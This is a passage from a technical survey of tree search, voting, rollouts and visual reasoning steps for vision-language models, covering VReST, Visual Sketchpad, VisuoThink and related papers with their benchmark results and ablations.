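One of the paper's examples is a puzzle in which each shape stands for a digit, and the model must find the value of the star. A circle, a star and a heart add up to 15, three circles add up to 12, and a star and two hearts add up to 16. In the reasoning path VReST chose, the first sub-question uses the row of circles to get circle = 4. The second uses the first row to get star + heart = 11, and the third uses the last row to get heart = 5. The final sub-question begins "Now we can answer the question", which marks a terminal node, and gives the answer 6. The ordinary chain of thought also reached star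 + heart = 11, but then gave 7 as the answer without using the last row.

In each iteration, VReST selects a node with the UCT rule ($c = 1$) and samples five next steps from it. It scores all five, moves to the best, and repeats the sampling and scoring from there until it reaches a terminal node or a depth of eight. An iteration normally produces a complete reasoning path rather than a single new step. VReST runs ten iterations by default.

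To score a step, VReST shows the model the image and the line so far and asks two questions: whether the sub-questions are useful, and whether the latest answer is correct. It takes the probability that the model's reply starts with "Yes" in each case, and combines the two probabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a geometric mean:

$$R = \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

The score is the geometric mean of two probabilities, so 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.69. This penalizes a step if either probability is low. A true but useless answer, with probabilities of 0.9 for truth and 0.1 for usefulness, scores 0.30, while an ordinary average would give it 0.50.

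When a line is finished, VReST replaces the score of each step on it with the average over that step and all later ones:

$$R(S_t) = \frac{1}{T - t + 1}\sum_{i=t}^{T} R(S_i)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the line. If three steps score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, their updated scores are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70. The first step's score rises because the later steps scored higher. Many versions of MCTS instead average the results of all visits to a node.

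After the last iteration, VReST can pick an answer in three ways:

- The greedy method starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring child at each step.
- The best-trace method computes the average step score of every line and takes the line with the highest average.
- The vote takes the ten highest-scoring lines and returns their most common answer. As ten iterations produce about ten finished lines, this is close to self-consistency over chains built by the search.

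### How much of the gain comes from voting

Zhang and colleagues tested VReST on 1,000 varied math questions with pictures from MathVista, 304 competition problems from MathVision, and 1,000 questions about scientific charts from CharXiv. The table shows accuracy in percent and also lists MathVista's geometry problems separately. Voting and best-of-N used ten chains.

| Method | MathVista | Geometry problems in MathVista | MathVision | CharXiv |
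|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55.7 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 29.5 |
| One chain-of-thought | 54.6 | 40.9 | 14.5 | 27.3 |
| Best-of-N | 57.7 | 44.7 | 19.1 | 31.8 |
| Voting over chains | 62.3 | 48.1 | 21.7 | 30.9 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 60.2 | 53.4 | 20.4 | 32.1 |
| VReST, best trace | 64.5 | 56.7 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| VReST, vote | 65.4 | 51.4 | 28.3 | 38.1 |

VReST with voting beats a single chain by 10.8 points on MathVista, but plain voting over ten chains provides 7.7 of those points. The remaining 3.1 points amount to 31 questions, and the tree search requires far more model calls than ten chains. Voting accounts for a smaller share of the gain on MathVision (7.2 of 13.8 points) and CharXiv (3.6 of 10.8).

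On MathVista's geometry problems, a single chain scored 7.7 points below the direct answer, and voting over ten chains only recovered the loss. VReST's best trace scored 8.2 points above the direct answer. Voting among VReST's traces lowered the result, so selecting a trace by the model's own scores was apparently more reliable than majority voting. On questions that MathVista tags as needing geometric reasoning, the best trace again scored highest, at 58.2%, compared with 50.6% for plain voting and 42.7% for one chain. These are the study's best results for tree search on spatial problems.

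The results for individual MathVision subjects are much less reliable, because each subject has only 19 problems. The paper highlights topology, where VReST's best trace solved ten problems and plain voting solved six. But on angle problems, direct answering solved eleven, the single chain two, and VReST's best trace three.

The Tree of Thoughts baseline was also a weak version of the method, because it sampled ten candidates at each step but kept only one. In the Game of 24, a version that kept one candidate solved 45% of the puzzles, compared with 74% for a version that kept more. The study did not test a beam search that keeps several lines of reasoning, so it does not establish that VReST's advantage comes from the UCT rule or from revisiting old branches. Picking the final line greedily from VReST's tree gave 60.0% on MathVista, almost the same as the Tree of Thoughts baseline and below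 plain voting. Much of VReST's advantage therefore seems to come from comparing several finished lines at the end.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with the smaller but newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On MathVista, one chain scored 58.7%, voting 64.2%, the greedy Tree of Thoughts 65.6%, and VReST with voting 67.4%. Voting alone again accounted for more than half of VReST's gain over one chain, although this time Tree of Thoughts scored slightly higher than voting.

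### Scores from a model that cannot see

In *VReST*, the scorer looks at the image as well as the text. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, for just one of its jobs, rating whether the sub-questions were useful. The percentages below are for VReST with voting:

| Version | MathVista | MathVision | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
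| Full VReST | 65.4 | 28.3 | 38.1 |
| Text-only model rates the sub-questions | 60.4 | 24.0 | 33.3 |
| No rating of the sub-questions | 63.3 | 25.0 | 34.7 |
| No rating of the latest answer | 63.8 | 25.7 | 34.8 |
| Only terminal nodes get a rating | 59.5 | 23.4 | 32.7 |

On all three sets, the search did better with no usefulness rating than with one from a model that could not see the image. On MathVista, the search with the text-only rating also scored below plain voting, which reached 62.3%. The swap changed the model as well as removing the image, so the change of model may explain part of the loss. Still, the result fits the overlapping-shapes example.

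Without ratings for intermediate steps, the search also scored lower than voting on MathVista. That version gave every unfinished node the same score of 0.5, so it had no basis for choosing one next step over another. The reasoning paths in a tree may also share early steps, which would make them less varied than ten independent chains.

Accuracy fell most when the text-only model wrote the reasoning steps. Even when the vision-language model did all the scoring, accuracy on MathVista was 55.1%, about the same as with a single ordinary chain of thought. A search can only choose among the steps the policy model proposes. In a failed example from the paper, the sub-answers were all correct, but the sub-questions did not break the problem down usefully.

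### Answering each sub-question separately

*Socratic-MCTS* (Acuna, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also builds a tree of sub-questions over an unchanging image, using a much larger open model, InternVL2.5-78B. For each sub-question, the model receives only the image and that sub-question, not the earlier steps. The team found this separation crucial for stopping errors from spreading. It addresses the weakness described in the last section, where models kept following a false sentence about the picture.

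The program rates a node by having the model finish the answer eight times with different closing phrases, such as "Summarizing, we have:", and checking how much the answers agree. It skips the tree if the model is confident enough in its direct answer. Agreement can be misleading because the model was often overconfident and ignored the reasoning it had been given.

Tree search improved accuracy by a small amount. On a multiple-choice part of MathVista, it scored 78.2%, against 76.3% for chain-of-thought and 74.0% for direct answers. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, it scored 53.7%, against 50.6% for chain-of-thought and 51.7% for direct answers. Nearly all of that gain came from subjects such as art and history. In science, technology and the remaining subjects, tree search scored 49.2%, which was better than chain-of-thought (47.9%) but worse than direct answers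 (50.7%).

Breaking a question into parts helped only when combined with a search. When Acuna and colleagues had the model divide the question and solve the parts in a fixed order, without a search, it scored 47.1% on the MathVista questions. They did not compare the search with voting over ordinary chains of thought, and they acknowledge that voting over many samples may be more practical.

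## Visual steps: drawings, redrawn states and generated images

VReST and *Socratic-MCTS* search over text while the image stays the same. A visual step adds a new or altered image to the model's context, where every later step on that branch can use it. In the chord problem, the model could add a copy of the figure with the radius and the perpendicular drawn in, then identify the right triangle from the picture.

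Lin and colleagues define a visual step made by code as follows. At step $i$ the model writes a thought $t_i$ and a piece of code $o_i$. A program $G$ runs the code on the current images $I$ and returns a new image $I'$, which joins the old ones:

$$I' = G(I, o_i), \qquad I \leftarrow I \cup I'$$

A search then branches on the thought, the code and the picture together. How far it can trust the picture depends on what produced it:

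| Kind of step | What makes the picture | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text sketch | The language model, as a grid of characters | Any square of the grid |
| Code drawing | A plotting library or vision tool, called by the model's code | The code can crash, the drawing can be useless, and a vision tool can miss an object |
| Redrawn state | An executor, a program that applies the model's move under the rules | The move can be bad, but the picture shows its true result |
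| Generated image | The model itself or a separate image generator | Any detail, with no error message |

In the four-by-four maze, an executor would reject the third move "right" because of the wall and redraw the map with the player still on the third square. The new picture would then contradict the false sentence about reaching the corner. VisuoThink, described in the next section, redraws maps in this way. The method needs the maze in a format that a program can read, which a photograph is not. World models, which generate images of a scene from new camera positions, have their own section.

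### Sketches made of characters

A text sketch is a borderline case of a visual step, since only text enters the context. *Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 maps and tiling puzzles as grids of characters, with the instruction "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." GPT-4 redrew the grid as it reasoned. The paper calls this prompt Visualization-of-Thought.

With the sketches, GPT-4 found a complete route on 14.7% of 496 maps, compared with 9.5% for chain-of-thought. On the tiling questions, accuracy rose from 54.2% with chain-of-thought to 63.9% with the sketches. Each question offered two orientations of a piece, so chain-of-thought did barely better than guessing. The vision version of GPT-4, which saw the maps as images and reasoned in ordinary text, found a complete route on only 5.7% of the maps.

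The model's last sketch matched the true state in only 26% of the navigation cases and 24% of the tiling cases. When it matched, the model answered correctly 65% and 77% of the time, respectively. From these figures, tiling accuracy with a wrong sketch works out at roughly 60%, so a search that could pick out the correct sketches could have improved accuracy.

Sketching does not help when a problem reduces to arithmetic. On questions about moving around a ring of twelve places, GPT-4 could add the clockwise steps and subtract the counterclockwise ones. It scored 52.5% with chain-of-thought prompting and 49.5% with sketching, a difference of six questions out of 200.

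### Drawings made by code

*Visual Sketchpad* (Hu, Shi et al., 2024) lets models draw by writing Python. The model writes a thought and some code, a program runs the code, and the resulting picture is added to the context. This repeats until the model ends the loop and answers. The model follows a single line of reasoning and doesn't search over alternatives.

For geometry problems, the model receives the figure together with the code that draws it, so it can add an auxiliary line using exact coordinates. For photographs, code can crop the image or call other neural networks that put boxes around objects or colour a scene by depth. In one example, GPT-4o was asked whether a red balloon was above or below a white one. The object detector found neither balloon and returned the picture without boxes, so GPT-4o switched to a tool that searches the photograph window by window.

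The gains for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o were large on some visual tasks. On V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.3%, and on a test of relative depth it rose from 71.8% to 83.9%. Accuracy on geometry rose only from 62.5% to 66.7%, even though GPT-4o usually drew sensible auxiliary lines. People given the same problems drew the same line 80% of the time.

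### Pictures and search, apart and together

Lin and colleagues combined Sketchpad's visual steps with search. They ran their ten tasks with text-only steps and with visual steps, using a single chain, self-consistency, best-of-N, beam search and MCTS for both. GPT-4o-mini proposed and scored the steps. MCTS ran for up to 30 iterations with at most four continuations per node. The table gives accuracy in percent and leaves out self-consistency, which was not the best method on any task.

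| Task | Text: one chain | Text: best-of-N | Text: beam | Text: MCTS | Visual: one chain | Visual: best-of-N | Visual: beam | Visual: MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 39.6 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 45.8 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| Maxflow | 30.9 | 39.8 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Isomorphism | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 86.1 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Connectivity | 53.9 | 60.9 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 85.9 | 91.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
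| Convexity | 91.0 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| Parity | 77.9 | 81.0 | 85.2 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| Chess winner | 56.4 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| V\* Bench | 46.2 | 53.4 | 37.8 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 55.0 | 64.3 | 62.2 |
| MMVP | 65.7 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
| BLINK | 62.2 | 65.5 | 59.8 | 66.2 | 58.2 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 68.7 |

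Maxflow, isomorphism and connectivity problems involve finding how much can flow from one point in a network to another, whether two networks have the same structure, and whether a path exists. On these problems, visual steps account for most of the gain. A single chain with visual steps beat every text-only search by at least 20 points, and adding search to the visual steps raised scores by another 7 to 14.

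Search helped more than visual steps in judging the parity and convexity of mathematical functions and the winner of a chess game. Text beam search raised the parity score from 77.9% to 85.2%, and visual steps added only two more points. On the chess task, text beam search scored highest of all the methods.

On Geometry3K and V\* Bench, combining visual steps with search raised accuracy more than either did alone. On Geometry3K, visual steps in a single chain lowered accuracy by 6.3 points and text-only search raised it by at most 6.2, but beam search over visual steps raised it by 14.6. On V\* Bench the corresponding changes were +2.9, +7.2 and +18.1. A plausible explanation is that a badly chosen line or crop causes errors in the later steps of a single chain, while a search can discard it and try another.

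The V\* Bench result is much firmer because that set has 238 questions, while Geometry3K has 48. On Geometry3K, the gap between text MCTS and visual beam search is four problems, and the loss from adding visual steps to a single chain is three. The pattern also depends on the model. The larger GPT-4o improved on Geometry3K from 54.2% to 62.5% with visual steps and no search.

Text beam search scored 8.4 points below a single text chain on V\* Bench and 13.9 below a direct answer. It also lost 2.4 points on BLINK, a mixed set of perception questions. MCTS gained on both sets with the same scorer. Beam search probably did worse because a text step cannot enlarge a small object, which leaves the scorer little basis for rating a claim about it, and because beam search cannot return to a good branch it has dropped. With visual steps, the model could crop the photograph, and beam search became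 the best method on V\* Bench.

### Is it the picture or the code?

The three network tasks show the largest gains from visual steps, but the pictures may not have produced them. In Visual Sketchpad, the model receives each network as an adjacency matrix, a table of numbers that already contains every link and its capacity. In the prompt, the model is invited to draw the network with networkx, a Python library that also has functions to compute the maximum flow, look for a path and test for isomorphism. A model that can run code could print the answer without looking at a drawing. Lin and colleagues reused these tasks and tools.

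Two results in Hu and colleagues suggest that the gains on Maxflow came from more than reading the finished drawing. First, they gave GPT-4o's drawings to LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that had no access to the code tools. Its score on Maxflow rose from 7.8% to 10.2% with 13 billion parameters and from 0.8% to 14.1% with 34 billion, while GPT-4o had gained 41 points by making the drawings. LLaVA-NeXT was a weak model, though, and may have been unable to read them. Second, GPT-4 Turbo reached 96.8% on Maxflow with Sketchpad, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, although it had benefited less from the pictures than GPT-4o on several photograph tasks. If reading the drawing were the hard part, GPT-4o should have scored higher.

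The gain also does not appear with every model. With the open model Qwen2-VL-72B, Lin and colleagues got 35.4% on Maxflow from a text chain and 12.5% from a chain with visual steps. Best-of-N raised the visual chain to 31.3%, still below the text chain.

Neither team ran a proper test, which would keep the code and remove the picture. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) ran a similar one with the newer Gemini-3.1-Pro. Its system, REIMAGIN, can call an image generator as well as Python and image-editing functions. In the control, the generator returned its input image unchanged and everything else stayed the same. The control still beat the model without tools on several tasks but did not match the full system, so both the code and the new images contributed.

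The gain on the network tasks in Lin and colleagues is therefore best attributed to tools. V\* Bench is better evidence that pictures help, because a crop represents a small object with more visual tokens, and no calculation on the text of the question can replace that. Even there, the object detector accounts for some of the gain.

### Three checks, five checks, seven checks

To score a step, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini several times whether the reasoning so far was valid, and took the share of "yes" verdicts. With five checks, the score can take only six values. This beat both a single yes-or-no verdict and a request for a score between 0 and 1. They also varied the number of checks, using MCTS with visual steps:

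| Checks per step | Geometry3K | Maxflow | Isomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.7 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| 5 | 52.1 | 94.5 | 93.0 |
| 7 | 58.3 | 97.7 | 96.1 |

Visual MCTS solved eight more Geometry3K problems with seven checks than with three, a gain about as large as the advantage of visual beam search over a text chain. With three checks, it fell below both visual best-of-N and text MCTS with five checks. The benefit of searching over pictures on that set therefore depended on running enough checks.

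The team then sorted 100 wrong answers from each method by hand, all from runs with visual steps. They used four categories:

- In a wrong decision, a correct answer was among the candidates and the method chose another.
- In an execution error, the model's code had a bug.
- In an ineffective operation, the new picture was unhelpful or misleading.
- In invalid reasoning, the argument itself was flawed.

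Under self-consistency and best-of-N, most errors arose during the reasoning, and the most common cause was faulty code, mainly on questions about photographs. Under beam search and MCTS, reasoning errors made up a smaller share and wrong decisions a larger one. Each method contributed exactly 100 errors, so the counts show its mix of errors but not how many it made overall. A search also produces more candidates, so it is more likely that a correct one is among them and can be overlooked. Still, Lin and colleagues found on inspection that the scorer caught obvious mistakes but let subtle ones through.

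When code crashes, the program running it reports the error, so no scorer is needed to detect the failure. Some of tree search's advantage on photographs may therefore come from dropping branches whose code failed. A single chain that retried failed code might gain part of that advantage with much less compute.

Chains with visual steps also need a higher token limit than text chains to work well. Lin and colleagues limited the number of tokens per chain on Maxflow and took a majority vote over the chains. Under tight limits, chains with visual steps did worse than text chains, probably because too few steps fitted. As the limit rose, they overtook the text chains by a wide margin. A vote that mixed both kinds of chain beat a vote over either kind alone, so the text chains were still solving some problems that the visual ones missed.

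### Images the model generates itself

Code can add a line to a diagram but cannot easily show the unseen back of a chair in a photograph, which an image generator can at least attempt. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) was an early attempt to make image generation part of the reasoning. Its method, MVoT, trains one model on three spatial tasks to alternate between sentences and images of the current state. The model generates the images as tokens. Because the text and image tokenizers were trained separately, MVoT adds a term to the training objective, the token discrepancy loss, which bridges the two and improves the images.

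The later paper *ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from BAGEL, an open model with 7 billion active parameters that can read and generate both text and images but had not had such training. On 500 spatial questions, BAGEL scored 47.4% when it reasoned in text and 41.2% when the team forced it to generate an image and continue from there. Replacing the generated image with a correct one, as if BAGEL had drawn it, raised accuracy only to 42.0%.

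For a search, the 0.8 matters more than the 6.2. A scorer that always picked a correct picture would have raised BAGEL's score by about 0.8 points, still leaving it below plain text. BAGEL's main problem was that it could not use the picture, and branching over more pictures does not fix that.

*Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested the version with a separate image generator. A vision-language model described a helpful image in one or two sentences, a generator drew it, and the model answered using both the original and the new image. Across 13 combinations of model and generator and ten tasks, the extra image lowered accuracy in 106 of 130 comparisons, by 3.7 points on average. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was the most accurate model on most of the tasks, had the largest drop, at 6.9 points.

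V\* Bench was again the extreme case, with an average loss of 21 points. Generators redraw the whole scene and change small details. For a question about a small blue stool, one generator made the stool large and white. On 43 V\* questions where the hint asked for a crop or a zoom, cropping the original pixels gave 72.1% accuracy, while having a generator make the edit gave 51.2%. The difference comes from how the picture was made, since the request was the same.

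In a hand-sorted sample of failures, though, 66% began with a bad hint, 28% with a faulty image and 6% with the final inference. On spatial tasks, the hint was often a generic instruction to zoom in, which left out what was needed to answer the question. A search over generated images would therefore have to branch on what to draw as well as on how the drawing turned out.

Correct images helped these models more than they helped BAGEL. On a maze task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.7% with text alone, 40.0% with generated images and 49.8% with correct ones. Using a perfect scorer to choose images could have added up to about ten points there, compared with accepting every generated image.

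Models improved in almost every case when asked whether an object would fit in a given place, gaining up to 23.8 points. Much of this gain may have come from writing the hint rather than from drawing the object in place. In a control by Yu and colleagues that used Qwen3-VL-8B and held the hint fixed, adding the image raised accuracy by 1.9 points, well within the margin of error.

### When the picture carries the plan

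*See2Think* (2026) points out that benchmarks for visual thinking often judge intermediate images by the final score, without matched interventions that would show whether the model used them. In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran such interventions on ThinkMorph, a version of BAGEL trained to reason in alternating text and images. They kept the question and the preceding text fixed, removed the image, and let the model continue.

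Removing the image cut accuracy on maze planning from 72.2% to 24.2%. Replacing it with a blank grey picture gave 23.5%, so the model needed the image's content. Removing the image changed accuracy by at most 2 points on jigsaws, charts and paired photographs, and raised it from 58.1% to 64.9% on V\* Bench. The model in the maze test was trained to put its plan into a picture, so a model trained to plan in text might not do as badly. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) similarly found that losing or corrupting an intermediate image hurt its own visual reasoning models more than losing the intermediate text.

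When the picture does contain the plan, generating several pictures helps. ThinkMorph starts an image from random noise and normally refines it in 49 steps, but Lu and colleagues found that the route through the maze is already readable after 8. They applied self-consistency to pictures, generating several rough sketches from different noise and stopping when three gave the same answer. This solved 80.3% of the mazes with an average of 39 refinement steps, compared with 71.7% for one finished picture with 49. Wrong routes tended to differ from each other, while correct ones agreed.

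Training can also teach a model to use its own pictures. Gu and colleagues first trained BAGEL to restore about 270,000 scrambled, blurred or otherwise altered images and describe the results. They then trained it on about 180,000 worked problems whose solutions include images. The trained model's average accuracy across twelve benchmarks was 11.3 points higher than that of BAGEL reasoning in text.

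The gain was largest, at 17.9 points, on four benchmarks that involve unseen viewpoints and other imagined states. That figure overstates the improvement because the baseline, BAGEL with text reasoning, often failed to finish its reasoning on those questions. Compared with BAGEL's direct answers, the gain is 6.9 points, and nearly all of it comes from MindCube, which shares a source or task type with the training data.

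The trained model seems to rely on its images. On one viewpoint benchmark, answers that followed a seriously defective image were wrong 67.8% of the time, compared with 47.4% for other answers. In one case, a generated panorama left out the desk and showed the sofa twice, and the model placed an object to match that faulty layout. A scorer that catches such defects would be useful here, but not with the untrained BAGEL.

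WM-VLM, a model by Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), generates the vectors that a vision encoder would produce for the next image, without generating a visible picture. In one task, it was given a shape before and after a rotation and had to apply the same rotation to a new shape. On flat shapes, it scored 87.5%, compared with 48.3% for the same base model fine-tuned on text alone. Across all five test sets, the gains ranged from 16 to 39 points. Setting the generated vectors to zero cut the flat-shape score to 14.0%, and replacing them with random vectors cut it to 23.5%, about the level of guessing among four options.

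Zha and colleagues trained WM-VLM first to predict the next visual state and then to reason with its predictions. When they trained both abilities together from the start, accuracy stayed near chance. A version that generated pixels reached only 47.3%, and replacing its images with blank white ones made no real difference, so it had evidently learned to ignore them.

Even useful images can become a hindrance as they accumulate. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) measured how well a model predicts the text of a worked solution with and without the solution's images in its context. On average, the images raised the prediction loss by 0.38 when there were three, 2.19 when there were five and 5.99 when there were nine. Images could still help when a chain had only a few, but when it had many, keeping only the text worked as well or better. A deep search over visual steps may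 therefore do better if it keeps only the latest image on each branch.

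## Rollouts: playing a step forward before choosing it

A search can judge a candidate step directly, as VReST does when it asks a model whether the latest answer is correct, or it can run a rollout first. In a rollout, the model continues from the candidate, usually along a single path, until it reaches an answer or a step limit. The search then judges the candidate by the result.

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a scorer that works without rollouts. It is a trained vision-language model that reads the image $I$, the question $q$ and the steps up to the candidate $s_i$. The score is the probability that it labels the candidate correct:

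$$\text{Score}(s_i) = P(+ \mid I, q, s_1, \ldots, s_i)$$

With rollouts, the policy model finishes the line $m$ times, giving finished lines $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, and the candidate's value is the share of them that succeed:

$$\hat{V}(s_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R(y_j)$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents this estimate as an option when learned scores are unreliable. $R$ is unknown during a real search, so the program needs a substitute, such as a scorer that rates the finished line of reasoning.

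A single rollout is a noisy measurement. Suppose the model reaches the correct answer 60% of the time from a good step and 20% from a poor one. If we run one rollout from each step and check the answers perfectly, the good step looks better 48% of the time and the poor one looks better 8% of the time. In the remaining 44%, both rollouts succeed or both fail, so the two steps tie.

Some methods try to predict the result of a rollout without running it. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), a judge model reads several unfinished attempts, along with how many tokens each has used and has left, and estimates how likely each is to end in a correct answer. *GPRM* (2026) instead uses a trained scorer that rates a step together with its complete continuation, so the policy model has to finish eight candidates before the program can choose one step.

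Short rollouts take less compute, but they may stop before the outcome is clear. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested them on text-only competition mathematics with Google's PaLM 2. The scorer in a beam search rated each candidate after up to one or three further steps instead of immediately. For the same amount of generation, this usually did worse than ordinary beam search or best-of-N. One reason is that looking $k$ steps ahead multiplies the amount of generation by $k + 1$. The paper also attributes the result to the scorer, since a stronger search finds more lines of reasoning that the scorer overrates.

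Longer rollouts worked better in a robot-planning experiment in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026). The robot succeeded in 23% of episodes when it simulated five steps ahead and in 36% when it simulated thirty, which took six times as much rollout computation. When it also observed the real result and replanned after every movement, the success rates rose to 30% and 52%. A five-step rollout usually ends far from the goal, so the planner has to compare a state close to the current one with a distant target.

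In reinforcement learning, "rollout" also means a complete attempt that a model generates for training. *TSR* (2026) uses the word this way, although its method for collecting better attempts includes a short lookahead of the kind described here.

### VisuoThink

*VisuoThink* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2025) combines rollouts with visual steps and needs no extra training. Each step is a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes what to do next, calls a tool to do it, and receives the result, which can include a new picture.

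To choose a step, the program does the following:

1. The model writes three candidate steps at temperature 0.8, and the tools carry out each one.
2. From each candidate, the model continues along a single line to a final result, at temperature 0.
3. The model reads the task, the steps so far, and the three candidates with their rollouts, and picks one, also at temperature 0.
4. The program adds the chosen step to the solution and starts again from there, up to a limit of ten steps.

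With $A_{t-1}$ for the steps so far, $s_t^i$ for candidate $i$ and $r_t^i$ for the result of its rollout, the choice is

$$\text{Select}(S_t) = \arg\max_{s_t^i \in S_t} \text{Vote}(A_{t-1}, s_t^i, r_t^i)$$

The vote is a single choice by a single model. The team found that one vote performed about as well as several.

The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) classifies VisuoThink as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), but Wang and colleagues call it only "inspired by MCTS". They describe no visit counts, no bonus for rarely visited branches and no return to a rejected step. VisuoThink is closer to a beam search that keeps one reasoning path and looks ahead before choosing each step.

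### A vote on a three-by-three map

For navigation and tiling, the tool is an executor, which returns a text message after each action and, optionally, a picture of the resulting state. In navigation, an action consists of a direction and a number of squares.

Take a simplified map of three by three squares. The player starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right. Obstacles fill the middle and right squares of the middle row. The model might propose these first steps:

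| Candidate | Player's position after it | Rest of the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Right 2 | Top right | The model tries "down 2", the executor refuses because of the obstacle, and the player ends at the top right |
| Down 2 | Bottom left | "Right 2" reaches the destination |
| Down 1 | Middle left | "Down 1" and "right 2" reach the destination |

Without the final maps, "right 2" and "down 2" look equally good, because each leaves the player two squares from the destination. A model that reads those maps correctly will pick "down 2" or "down 1", either of which is fine. If it picks "down 2", the program makes that move and requests three new candidates from the bottom left.

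The rollout could still be misleading. The model might follow "right 2" by walking back to the start and reaching the destination the other way, which would make a wasted move look harmless. It might also miscount after "down 2" and stop one square short, making a good move look bad.

### Geometry in two phases

VisuoThink solves geometry problems by drawing first and calculating afterwards. The model writes code for a plotting library to add auxiliary lines, such as a perpendicular or a segment joining two points, and receives the redrawn figure each time. It writes a marker when it has finished drawing, then turns the relations in the figure into equations with one unknown and uses Python to solve them. In the chord problem, it would draw the radius and the perpendicular, then solve $x^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$.

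A geometry rollout ends in a number. In the paper's illustration, the model has to find the area of a triangle in a figure with two quadrilaterals of areas 36 and 16, and the rollouts end in 8, 48 and −5. An area cannot be negative, which rules out −5, but to choose between 8 and 48 the model has to judge the reasoning behind each answer.

### The results

The geometry problems come from two sets. Geometry3K here refers to the 48-problem subset that Visual Sketchpad used. Geomverse-109 contains 90 problems, because the team picked 109 and then dropped those with poor diagrams. The models are GPT-4o (November 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and the open model Qwen2-VL-72B. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column shows the difference that search made as a number of problems.

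| Set and model | Chain-of-thought | Visual Sketchpad | Sketchpad with equation solver | VisuoThink without search | VisuoThink with search | Problems added by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geomverse, GPT-4o | 11.1 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 24.4 | 28.9 | 4 |
| Geomverse, Qwen2-VL | 5.6 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 19.0 | 25.6 | 6 |
| Geomverse, Claude | 14.4 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 1 |
| Geometry3K, GPT-4o | 20.8 | 22.9 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 3 |
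| Geometry3K, Qwen2-VL | 18.8 | 17.0 | 14.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 2 |
| Geometry3K, Claude | 37.5 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 3 |

On Geometry3K, a gain of about six points is three problems. Claude with search beat the best baseline there by one problem.

The spatial tasks are harder versions of Wu and colleagues' Visualization-of-Thought tasks. In the original tiling task, the model chose between two orientations of a piece. Here it has to name a piece, list the squares it will cover, and say whether to fit or remove it, which is why chain-of-thought scores close to zero. In navigation, the level is the number of straight stretches in the route. In Wu and colleagues' maps, a route with $k$ stretches can take $2^{k+1}$ shapes, which gives 16, 32 and 64 at levels 3 to 5. The sets have 16, 31 and 62 maps, so they probably cover nearly every shape.

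In the baseline with an executor, the model gets the executor's text messages but still draws the map itself in characters.

| Task and model | Chain-of-thought | Text sketches | Sketches with executor's text | VisuoThink without search | VisuoThink with search | Problems added by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 (16 maps), GPT-4o | 18.8 | 25.0 | 62.5 | 81.2 | 93.8 | 2 |
| Level 3, Qwen2-VL | 6.7 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 81.3 | 5 |
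| Level 3, Claude | 37.5 | 56.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 | 93.8 | 2 |
| Level 4 (31 maps), GPT-4o | 3.2 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 32.3 | 61.3 | 9 |
| Level 4, Qwen2-VL | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 2 |
| Level 4, Claude | 3.2 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 38.7 | 61.3 | 7 |
| Level 5 (62 maps), GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 19.4 | 5 |
| Level 5, Claude | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 41.9 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Tiling (119 puzzles), GPT-4o | 0.8 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 19.3 | 51.2 | 38 |
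| Tiling, Qwen2-VL | 0.0 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 20.2 | 13 |
| Tiling, Claude | 0.8 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 4 |

Search improved every result in both tables. The size of the gain varies enormously, from one problem in 90 to 38 in 119.

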